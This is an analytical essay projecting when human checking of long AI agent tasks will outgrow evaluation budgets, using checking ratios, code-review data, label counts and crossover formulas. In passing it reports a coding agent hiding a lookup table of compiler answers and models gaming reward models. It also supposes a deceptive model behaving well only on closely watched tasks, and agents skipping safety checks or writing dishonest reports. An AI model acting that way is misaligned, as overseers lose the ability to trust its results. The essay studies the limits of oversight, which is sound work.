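| Grading against detailed requirements (Starace and colleagues) | 48 | 12 to 30 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Reading a whole run (illustration) | 27 | 28 | about 1 |

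### Fast checks are often wrong

A checking ratio means little unless we also know how accurate the check is, because a person can approve work in a second without examining it. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether an agent had completed tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. In one task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location. People who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 case out of 10. Those who also looked through the agent's steps were right in 4 out of 8, and those who compared sources with one another or reran a step were right in 17 out of 23. The samples are small and people chose their own methods, so some of the difference may come from careful people choosing careful methods.

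The most thorough way to check an answer is to work it out again. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of people verifying the answers of web-browsing agents, found that some participants ignored the agent's answer and redid the task in their own browser. Their checking ratio was presumably close to 1. Tools that help people check may not save time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every form of AI assistance tested made raters slower.

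### Does the ratio stay the same as tasks get longer?

For a projection, the present value of the ratio matters less than whether it changes as tasks lengthen. A power law is a simple way to describe this:

$$T(L) = aL^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{T(L)}{L} = aL^{\beta-1}$$

Here $L$ is the task length in human hours, $T$ is the checking time in hours, and $a$ is the checking time for a one-hour task. The second expression is the checking ratio. If the exponent $\beta$ is 1, the ratio is the same at every task length. The ratio falls as tasks get longer if $\beta$ is below 1, and rises if $\beta$ is above 1.

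If task length doubles every $d$ months, an exponent of $\beta$ makes checking time double every $d/\beta$ months. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, checking time doubles every 4.5 months when $\beta$ is 0.8 and every 3 months when it is 1.2. The next table starts from GDPval's average (109 minutes to check a 404-minute task) and extends it to longer tasks. The last row is the task length after two years of growth from 27 hours at METR's pace.

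| Task length | Hours to check, β = 0.8 | Hours to check, β = 1 | Hours to check, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 24 | 45 | 86 |
| 2,700 hours | 220 | 730 | 2,400 |

**Why β might be below 1.** For $\beta$ to be below 1, checking has to become easier relative to doing as tasks get longer. The usual ground for optimism is Leike's point that checking is easier than doing, but this implies only that the ratio of checking time to doing time is below 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and the ratio is 0.27, checking is always easier than doing, yet checking time still grows as fast as task length.

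Checking time grows more slowly than working time when most of the work is a search. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant, and the gap widens as the number grows. Similarly, an agent's week-long hunt for a bug may end in a ten-line fix, and the reviewer can ignore the dead ends. Some parts of a review also take the same time regardless of the project's length, such as learning the project's purpose, which a reviewer has to do only once.

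*When Should Users Check?* (2025) provides some evidence that part of the time each check takes is fixed. People supervised agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. When they checked partway through instead of only at the end, each check took 38% less time, because they had only the latest steps to consider. If each check covered half the steps, a check time proportional to the number of steps would have fallen by 50%, and the observed 38% corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.7. The tasks took only about four minutes each, though, and the same relation may not hold for a task of four weeks.

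**Why β might be about 1.** *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some of which depend on what the user wants and can't be guessed. The output grows in proportion to the task, and a meaningful check has to cover at least some fixed share of it. In this model, better agents reduce the share that people must inspect but leave β at 1. Liang's simulations give values between 0.999 and 1.004, but these aren't evidence about real checking, because the simulation adds a fixed amount of effort for every decision. Liang acknowledges that the linear growth follows from the assumptions. The model is more useful for showing when checking time would not grow in proportion to the task. If software can test the result, human checking time may stop growing altogether. If one high-level choice settles many smaller ones, human effort may grow slightly more slowly than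 the task.

$\beta$ might be above 1 because the parts of a long piece of work can interact. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of parts more than quadruples the number of pairs. If a reviewer had to consider every pair, $\beta$ would be close to 2. In a well-designed project, each part interacts with only a few others, so the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of parts. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' features often worked alone but failed in combination, which suggests that agents do not always design projects this well.

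Reviewers also lack the context that the person or agent doing the work builds up. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that scientists delegate to agents, a reviewer must first work out what the agent was trying to compute, then check each step against that aim, and then decide whether any departures are harmless. If a run takes days to read, the reviewer may also forget the early steps and have to reread them.

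Hidden shortcuts may also become harder to find as programs grow. The 2,900-line table in which the coding agent stored a compiler's answers was conspicuous. In a program a hundred times larger, a similar table could be a small fraction of one directory, and a reviewer would need to understand much of the surrounding code to see that the program's output came from the table.

The mix of tasks may change as well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first widely used AI products produced output that people can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. If developers train agents on the easily checked work first, the remaining work will take longer to check relative to its length. Average checking time could then grow faster than task length even if $\beta$ is exactly 1 within each kind of work.

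If two answers are easy to compare, a checker can redo the task and compare results, so the ratio of checking time to task time should not rise much above 1. With GDPval's figures as the starting point and a $\beta$ of 1.2, the ratio would reach 1 for tasks of about 4,700 hours. But redoing a task does not reveal whether the agent's version contains a concealed flaw, so this limit does not apply to every full-trajectory check.

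The evidence on $\beta$ is very thin. Estimates made by comparing benchmarks vary widely with the pair chosen. Comparing GDPval with PaperBench gives a $\beta$ of 0.96 if grading takes 12 hours and 1.43 if it takes 30. Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index gives −1.55, which would mean that longer tasks take less time to check. These numbers mostly reflect differences in the kind of work, its quality and the thoroughness of the check. A proper measurement would have the same reviewers check similar work of different lengths to the same standard of accuracy. OpenAI may already have much of the data needed. The 220 GDPval tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and the company's software timed the reviews, so sorting those times by task length would give a first estimate for outcome checks.

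Until someone does this, a $\beta$ of 1 is a reasonable default, and trying 0.8 and 1.2 shows how much the answer depends on it. A reasonable value for the ratio is 0.25 for a careful outcome check and 1 for reading a whole run. These values are illustrative, and a $\beta$ outside 0.8 to 1.2 would not be surprising.

### A company whose code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies have already faced a version of this problem, because programmers normally review one another's changes before adopting them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212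 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The developers started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and that changes affecting everyone account for the rest. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

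The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the proportion with a human comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%.

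Even so, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reviewers may have checked less deeply because they ran out of time. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month both before and after the increase, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra load with quick approvals. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which would normally give reviewers more to comment on. At an assumed reading speed of 300 lines an hour, reading everything the average developer changed in a month would have taken roughly 17 hours before the target and 42 hours in April 2026.

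Alternatively, the changes may have needed less human checking. A reviewer who approved code without comment may still have read it. The automated reviewer may already have caught the obvious problems, and AI-written code may have improved. The steady rate of reversals fits this explanation.

Reversals are a crude measure, however. They capture faults that someone notices quickly and fixes by removing the whole change, but they miss slow damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also found that, for changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-written changes needed less attention. The evidence that reviewers reached a limit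 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could safely do less, though both explanations may be partly true.

Other data on code review are mixed. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites records of more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%. Review time could mean the total time spent reviewing, in which case the time per change hardly moved, or the time each change spends in review, which would then have nearly doubled. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend towards more human review on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The share of merged agent-written changes that nobody had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. But the only reviewer of an agent's change was often the developer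 who had asked for it, and whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether those reviews count as independent.

None of these records shows how many hours people spent reading. Those hours would be a poor guide to $\beta$ anyway, because reviewers under pressure spend whatever time they have, even if a reliable check would take longer. A company can tolerate some hurried review, since tests and users will catch many of the faults it misses. Hurried review is a bigger problem in feedback-based training, because careless approvals also shape the reward. A projection for training therefore has to use the hours a reliable check requires, even where the hours people spend have stopped rising.

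## How many evaluations training needs and who can supply them

To find the human hours needed for a round of training, multiply the time per check by the number of checks. The number of checks is harder to find. Published figures range from under a thousand to more than a million, and AI companies now keep most of their figures private.

### Published counts of human judgments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons because each simulated robot had one simple skill to learn. A language model has to handle requests of every kind, so people have to judge much more of its behaviour. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt.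 Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

A year later, Meta collected a larger set of more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, which kept the reward model up to date as the language model changed. More recent public collections are smaller. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains just over 40,000 human preference judgments.

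According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), the leading companies now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good result on one task. In an example from OpenAI's medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns reward for advising a pulse check, a defibrillator, CPR and 16 other things. A grader, usually another AI model, can score any number of attempts against the same rubric.

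Writers often spend ten hours or more on one rubric, and the article's sources in the data industry say that companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics take a million hours, or about 500 people working full-time for a year. Those sources sell data and benefit if demand looks large, so their figure may be too high. But even a tenth of those hours is far more work than the 2017 experiments needed.

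### One judgment, many unseen runs

A reward model lets a developer get more out of each human judgment. It usually starts as a language model that can already tell many good answers from bad ones, so the judgments mainly teach it which differences people care about.

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the language model wrote about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored all of them without human help. That is roughly eight scored answers for each human ranking. The ratio could be higher, because scoring another answer takes only computing time.

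The limit comes from errors in the reward model. Training rewards any answer that scores highly, even by mistake, and the longer training continues, the more of these mistakes the language model exploits. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that a language model soon learns to game it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of the human, so they always knew the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller models, both scores rose at first, but then the true score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. The gap between the scores was smaller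 when the smaller model had been trained on more comparisons. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. A grader can apply a rubric to a million runs, but it covers only the faults its writer thought of. If a customer-service rubric leaves out the eligibility check, an agent that skips the check can still get full marks on every run. Larger tasks also need longer rubrics. In PaperBench, each reproduction needed 416 requirements on average.

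### A thousand expensive labels

Training on long tasks may need few human labels, according to an informal estimate from an online discussion among alignment researchers. The researchers were discussing models that can take in a million tokens or more at once, which is far too much for people to read from scratch for every label. But if a model has already had plenty of feedback on short inputs, perhaps about a thousand labels on long ones would be enough. A developer with a $2 million budget could then spend $2,000 on each label, which buys ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time at $200 an hour.

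Ten hours is long by the standards of feedback-based training. With a checking ratio of 0.25, it is enough time for a careful outcome check of a 40-hour task, but not enough time to read everything. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute, so the engineer would have to know the material already or skim most of it.

A more generous version of the estimate assumes that 100 skilled employees each spend five days per label, so together they finish 1,000 labels in 50 days. That is 40,000 hours of work, which costs $8 million at the same hourly rate. If the 50 days are working days, they take ten weeks, and at METR's latest pace the length of tasks that agents can complete grows by more than half in that time. The last labels would therefore describe runs by an outdated model. Feeding each label into training as it arrives would reduce this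 problem, but each label would still describe a run that was at least five days old.

The cost depends heavily on the number of labels. The table below assumes 27-hour tasks, evaluators paid $100 an hour, and the earlier illustrative ratios of 0.25 for an outcome check and 1 for reading a whole run.

| Number of checks | Outcome checks | Reading whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the informal estimate) | 6,750 hours, $0.7 million | 27,000 hours, $2.7 million |
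| 33,000 (rankings for InstructGPT) | 223,000 hours, $22 million | 891,000 hours, $89 million |
| 1.4 million (comparisons for Llama 2) | 9.5 million hours, $945 million | 38 million hours, $3.8 billion |

The figures are for one run per check, so comparing two runs could cost up to twice as much. A large AI company could pay for anything in the first two rows. The bottom row would be a serious expense even for OpenAI, and no developer would collect that many labels on tasks this long. Whether developers can afford human checks therefore depends heavily on whether a thousand labels are enough for training that once took a million.

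### Does feedback on short tasks carry over to long ones?

The low estimate of 1,000 comparisons assumes that a reward model trained on short tasks has already learned most of what it needs to judge long ones. The estimate depends on this assumption because a reward model trained from scratch on 1,000 comparisons would be below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using material that ranged from third-grade science to university level. The models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions. Because hard questions are expensive to label and their labels contain more mistakes, a developer can sometimes get better results by collecting easy ones.

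In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the three easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to the two hardest levels. The scores were good enough to pick out better solutions and to improve a model through reinforcement learning, although nobody had supplied labels for the hard problems. This result is more hopeful than that of the analogy test Leike described, in which a large model learned little about reward modelling from a small model's labels. The two results are compatible, because the labels in Leike's test were often wrong, whereas Sun and colleagues used correct labels on easier problems. A developer who has people check short tasks carefully is closer to Sun and colleagues' setup.

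But the solution to a hard mathematics problem still fits on a page or two, and a mistake in it looks much like a mistake in an easier solution. A 27-hour task can go wrong in ways that a half-hour task can't. For example, an early decision can cause trouble a thousand steps later, or features can work separately but fail together. A reward model can't learn to recognise these faults from short runs that don't contain them. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a reward model on short agent runs and measures how many human labels it then needs on runs a hundred times longer. The experiment would be worth doing because its result could change the cost by a factor of a thousand.

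A second way to economise is to combine a few careful labels with many quick ones. A developer might collect hundreds of thousands of quick labels and 1,000 careful ones, train the reward model on the quick labels, and then train an extra output to predict how the careful label will differ. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared cheap, error-prone labels with expensive, accurate ones on yes-or-no language tasks. Buying only cheap labels was best at some budgets, and buying only expensive ones was best at others. At budgets in between, a mixture gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone.

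Mixing quick and thorough labels should help less when the quick labels are all wrong in the same way. If hurried evaluators miss faults at random, the errors average out over many labels. If they all miss the same well-hidden shortcut, the quick labels train the reward model to favor it, and the few thorough labels have to contain enough examples of the shortcut to correct this. If the shortcut appears in one run in 500, a set of 1,000 thorough labels would contain about two examples.

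A deceptive model would be an even harder case. If it behaved well on short tasks because it could tell that people check them closely, its good results on those tasks would be weak evidence of how it would behave on long ones.

Record spending on human data also counts against the most optimistic view, that models can generalise widely from a thousand labels. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois quoted in *Feeding the machine*, points out that if AI companies are right about how well their models generalise, they should need less human data as the models improve. Instead, they were spending more on data than ever, and their gains came from datasets made for increasingly narrow purposes. The evidence is not conclusive, because much of that money went on new subjects, not longer tasks, and companies may buy data because it pays off even where they could manage without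 it.

### What evaluators cost and what companies spend

Pay depends on expertise. *Feeding the machine* reports about $30 an hour at the platform run by Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers of human data. The experts who reviewed office work for GDPval cost about $47 an hour at typical wages. The news site ForkLog reported that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120. It also expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months. The $100 an hour in the table is therefore reasonable for a specialist today but may soon be too low for top experts.

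Total spending is known only roughly. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for most of it. Estimates for individual suppliers also differ. The Verge article gives Scale AI's reported 2024 revenue as $870 million, while SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts it above $1.4 billion.

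The available figures for individual developers are plans and forecasts. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and training environments (simplified copies of software where agents can practise), and expected this to reach $8 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a lower forecast of $500 million for a single year's training data, with spending expected to fall. The lower figure is for acquiring data and may leave out environments. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments.

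Only part of this money pays people to judge agents' work. The rest pays for environments, tasks, rubrics and the suppliers' margins. If a tenth of OpenAI's planned $1 billion paid for human checks at $100 an hour, it would buy a million hours. That is enough to check the outcomes of about 148,000 tasks of 27 hours each, or to read about 37,000 whole runs.

The planned budget also grows much more slowly than task length. An eightfold rise in five years is a doubling every 20 months, while METR's measure of task length doubles every 3.6 months. If pay for top experts doubles over the same period, the larger budget would buy only four times as many hours. Plans made in 2025 are a weak guide to spending in 2030, and a company that found human checks valuable could move money from its much larger computing budget.

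### Why qualified people may run out first

A developer that can afford enough checks may still be unable to hire enough specialists to finish them in time. Suppose it wants 33,000 outcome checks, the number of rankings used for InstructGPT, on tasks that take a person a month. If checking takes a quarter as long as the task, each check takes about 42 hours. The total is 1.4 million hours, which at $100 an hour costs $138 million, well within the budgets above. But to finish within three months, before the model has changed too much, the developer needs about 2,800 specialists working full-time.

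Finding that many people at once is hard. In early 2024, Scale AI had to turn to Mercor, then a young recruitment company, to find 1,200 software engineers. People who can judge a month of work in chip design or drug development are scarcer than software engineers. Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors, says that AI developers need thousands of subject experts and that traditional recruiters take months to find them. Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, which recruits university graduates and specialists for this work, told The Verge that the company could not meet demand.

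The total supply of evaluators looks ample by comparison. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports that Surge AI alone has more than a million labellers and experts. But someone who can tell which of two chatbot answers is clearer may be unable to evaluate a change to a large codebase, and the share of people who can judge a task shrinks as the task gets longer. Higher pay draws specialists from other jobs within months, but training new ones takes years. AI may free some specialists by taking over their ordinary work, although people who stop doing a job gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

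The shortage is likely to be worst in AI research, where many of the people best able to check an agent's work are the developer's own researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the amount of oversight that AI research needs from the capacity to provide it. Automation could increase that capacity by taking over routine coding and producing better checking tools. It could also reduce capacity if companies keep fewer researchers or if those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Agents that work faster than people also produce more experiments and decisions to review. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use any time they save to make models more capable, which would add to the work that needs checking.

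### Agents already outwork researchers at OpenAI

The amount of agent work at OpenAI is growing quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher suggests that the ratio nearly doubled in about two months, if OpenAI calculated both figures the same way.

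At the earlier estimate of 9.4 hours of reading per hour of agent output, reading everything that agents produced in August would have taken about 29 full-time readers per researcher, or fewer if the agents were often waiting for experiments. Nobody had to score all of these runs, because they were everyday work, not training runs. But the same researchers would be the natural evaluators for training on such tasks, and they already had far more agent work than they could read.

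The researchers did follow some of the work closely. Over the preceding six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The success rates on these tasks therefore partly reflect the researchers' help, and the agents' independent horizon was shorter than those rates suggest. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and excluded uncertain cases.

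Developers can also collect human judgments from interventions at almost no extra cost. A researcher who stops an agent and corrects its approach has identified a bad step and often shown a better one. Users outside the company do the same, and *Feeding the machine* notes that the makers of the coding tool Cursor advertise their users' activity as the kind of training data that AI companies pay for. The people making these corrections already understand the project, which saves much of the time a check would take. However, their corrections cover only the faults they noticed, and will become rarer as agents need less help, just when tasks are getting longer.

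## Calculating the crossover date

A round of human checks costs more as tasks get longer. The crossover date is when that cost reaches the evaluation budget. The dates below are illustrations, not published forecasts.

### The formula

Suppose tasks are $L_0$ hours long at a starting date $t_0$ and double in length every $D$ months. At a later date $t$, their length is

$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/D}$$

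If the checking ratio is $r$, one check takes $rL(t)$ hours. A round of $N$ checks by people who earn $w$ an hour then costs $N r w L(t)$. Crossover comes when this cost equals the budget $B$, and solving for the date gives

$$t^* = t_0 + D \log_2 \frac{B}{N r w L_0}$$

The denominator is the human time a round takes at the starting date. The logarithm is the number of times that figure can double before it reaches the budget, and multiplying by $D$ converts doublings to months. If a round already takes more time than the budget allows, the logarithm is negative and the crossover date is in the past.

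For example, the starting length could be 27 hours, which Kinniment and colleagues found for the best public models in November 2026. A developer wants 1,000 outcome checks, each a fifth as long as the task, from engineers who earn $200 an hour. One check takes 5.4 hours and costs $1,080, so a round costs $1.08 million. A budget of $2 million is 1.85 times as much, so task length can grow by 0.89 of a doubling before a round exceeds the budget. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the budget covers a round until about February 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the budget covers a round until May 2027.

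The ratio of 0.2 is near the low end of the GDPval estimates, and the pay is the engineer's rate from the informal thousand-label estimate. With a ratio of 0.25 and pay of $100, a round would cost $675,000, and crossover would come 2.4 months later at the faster pace.

Part of the calculation needs no forecast of AI progress. The longest task that the developer can afford to check is

$$L^* = \frac{B}{N r w}$$

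The doubling time determines only when agents reach that length. The next table gives the length and the date for several budgets, using a ratio of 0.2 for outcome checks and 1 for reading whole runs.

| Budget per round | Checking ratio | Longest affordable task | Crossover, doubling every 3.6 months | Crossover, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.2 | 50 hours | February 2027 | May 2027 |
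| $20 million | 0.2 | 500 hours | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| $200 million | 0.2 | 5,000 hours | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| $2 million | 1 | 10 hours | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| $200 million | 1 | 1,000 hours | June 2028 | December 2029 |

### Ten times the money buys a year or two

The crossover date depends on the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in money delays it by the same amount. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. In the example, the first $2 million lasts about three months, and another $198 million adds only two years. Making a round ten times cheaper, such as by needing a tenth as many checks, has the same effect as multiplying the budget by ten.

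A budget of $2 million is small for a large AI company. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. At that rate, one researcher's agents would use up $2 million in 87 days. A company that valued human checks could probably pay for far more of them than the example assumes, but the delay in the crossover date would grow only with the logarithm of the budget.

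In the example, a $2 million budget is already too small to pay for reading whole runs. It covers 1,000 tasks of ten hours each, and extending METR's 3.6-month trend back from 27 hours puts tasks at ten hours in June 2026. The slower trend puts this in January, because slower growth means tasks were already longer a few months ago. METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 points to the earlier part of that range, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure could have been below ten.

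Training continued through the first half of 2026. After the crossover date, a particular method of checking, at a particular number of checks and task length, exceeds a developer's budget. The developer can then increase the budget, check less thoroughly or use shorter tasks.

### A shorter starting length

For delegated research, the curve through OpenAI's October success rates gave a horizon of only about two hours. Three hours is a reasonable starting length for such work, after allowing for growth since then and rounding up. At that length, a round of 1,000 checks costs $120,000, and crossover comes 3.2 doublings later than in the main example, or 11 months later at the faster pace and 22 months later at the slower one.

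OpenAI's figures also implied a doubling time of about five months. With that doubling time and a three-hour start, $2 million is enough until July 2028 and $200 million until May 2031. This is probably a better guide than the 27-hour figure for training on real research tasks, although the doubling time comes from only two curves.

However, the cheaper round may cost more than it appears to. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, the evaluators must know it too, and such people are scarce and expensive. If they cost $1,000 an hour instead of $200, the higher pay would cancel 2.3 of the 3.2 doublings.

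### Checking time and budgets that grow at other rates

The formula assumes that checking time grows in proportion to task length and that the budget stays flat. Relaxing both assumptions gives a more general version. Let $\beta$ be the exponent that relates checking time to task length, $G$ the number of months in which the budget doubles, and $C_0$ and $B_0$ the cost of a round and the budget at the starting date. Then

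$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{\log_2(B_0/C_0)}{\beta/D - 1/G}$$

The denominator is the growth rate of checking costs minus the growth rate of the budget, both in doublings per month. With a flat budget and a $\beta$ of 1, the formula reduces to the first one. If the budget doubles as fast as checking costs, the denominator is zero, and a budget that covers the checks today will always cover them.

| Assumption changed | $2 million, 3.6 months | $2 million, 7 months | $200 million, 3.6 months | $200 million, 7 months |
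|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | February 2027 | May 2027 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| Starting length of 3 hours | February 2028 | April 2029 | February 2030 | February 2033 |
| β of 0.5 | June 2027 | December 2027 | May 2031 | September 2035 |
| β of 1.5 | January 2027 | March 2027 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Budget doubles every year | April 2027 | February 2028 | February 2030 | June 2037 |

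Halving β doubles the time until crossover. This hardly matters for a developer with $2 million, because tasks have little time to lengthen before the money runs out. For a developer with $200 million, a β of 0.5 instead of 1.5 delays crossover by three years at the faster pace and nearly six at the slower one. Those values are deliberately extreme. At the faster pace, crossover comes in September 2029 with a β of 0.8 and in October 2028 with a β of 1.2.

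These figures assume that the ratio is 0.2 for today's 27-hour tasks, whatever β is. But the best measurement of the ratio comes from GDPval's tasks, which take about seven hours. If the ratio is 0.2 at that length, β also affects what a round costs now. With a β of 1.5, the ratio at 27 hours is 0.4, a round costs $2.2 million, and the $2 million budget was no longer enough by mid-November 2026. With a β of 0.5, the ratio at 27 hours is 0.1, and the same budget is enough until January 2028. One careful measurement of how long people take to check 27-hour tasks would remove this part of the uncertainty.

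A growing budget helps most when it grows nearly as fast as costs. Doubling the budget every year delays the date when checking outgrows $200 million by one year if task length doubles every 3.6 months, but by six years, to June 2037, if it doubles every seven months. The 2037 date isn't realistic because the budget would by then be about $300 billion a round. At $200 an hour, that would buy 1.5 billion hours of work, or a year's full-time work from 750,000 specialists. If the budget started at $200 million and doubled only every 20 months, as in OpenAI's reported plans, it would be enough until August 2029 with task length doubling every 3.6 months, six months longer than a flat budget.

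Rising pay has the opposite effect, but a small one. If specialists' pay doubled every five years and the budget stayed flat at $200 million, the crossover would come six weeks sooner at the faster pace.

### Which inputs matter most

If the estimate for the starting length, the number of checks, the ratio or pay is half its true value, the projected date will be one doubling time too late. The next table converts the plausible range of each input into months.

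| Input | Range | Doublings | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2 million to $200 million | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| Number of checks | 1,000 to 33,000 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Starting length | 3 to 27 hours | 3.2 | 11 months | 22 months |
| Checking ratio | 0.2 to 1 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Hourly pay | $100 to $200 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |

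A developer chooses its own budget and knows what it pays, so those two rows are mostly uncertain only to outsiders, but even developers are unsure how many checks they need. If a round took 33,000 checks, the number of rankings used for InstructGPT, instead of 1,000, even a $200 million budget would be enough only until August 2027 at the faster pace. If it took 1.4 million, the number of comparisons collected for Llama 2, a round would cost $1.5 billion, and $200 million would have been too little since January 2026. The crossover date therefore depends more on how much human feedback a model needs on long tasks, once it has had plenty on short ones, than on any plausible error in the ratio or in pay.

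The starting length is also hard to measure. ErnestScribbler tested an error of a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings and would move the crossover date by about four months at the faster pace. A 10% error in the doubling time, more than any variation in that analysis produced, would move the date in the $200 million example by less than three months. If these were the only errors, the starting length would matter more than the doubling time until the budget was about 4,000 times the cost of a round today.

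The larger doubt about the doubling time is which trend applies, since the acceleration that Epoch AI found may not extend to work that needs human judges. Using seven months instead of 3.6 moves the crossover date by more than two years for a developer with $200 million, but by only three months for one with $2 million.

It is also uncertain whether either trend will continue. A $200 million budget runs out only when tasks reach 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one person's work. Fithian found that outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. This gives some support for treating each doubling as an equal step, but the 228 tasks in the analysis provide no evidence about projects that take years. Forecast ranges are wide even over short periods. In January 2026, Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the best horizon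 at the end of the year were about 15 and 40 hours, a difference of 1.4 doublings.

METR's 27-hour figure also describes public models, but developers train models they have not yet released. If a company's newest model is six months ahead of the public ones, every date in the example comes six months earlier for that company.

### Training on tasks shorter than the model's limit

The formula assumes that developers train on tasks at the model's 50% horizon, but they can use shorter ones. With $2 million, they can keep checking a thousand 50-hour tasks per round indefinitely, as long as pay and the checking ratio don't rise. After the crossover date, the tasks people check would be shorter than those the model can do.

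However, the gap in length between the tasks models complete and the tasks people check would grow quickly. At the faster pace, models would be completing 2,700-hour tasks by November 2028, 54 times as long as any task people had checked. Training would then depend on good behaviour carrying over from the checked tasks to the longer ones.

Agents also fail less often on shorter tasks, which leaves evaluators fewer failures to find. On the curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method, an agent succeeds at about 88% of tasks that are a tenth as long as its horizon. Suppose training a reward model requires a fixed number of failed runs. The developer then has to check about four times as many runs, but each takes a tenth of the time, so a round takes about 40% as much checking time as before. This delays the crossover by 1.3 doublings of the horizon, rather than the 3.3 that the shorter length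 alone would suggest. The calculation applies less well when evaluators are looking for bad conduct, because an agent can reach the right result and still skip a safety check or write a dishonest report.

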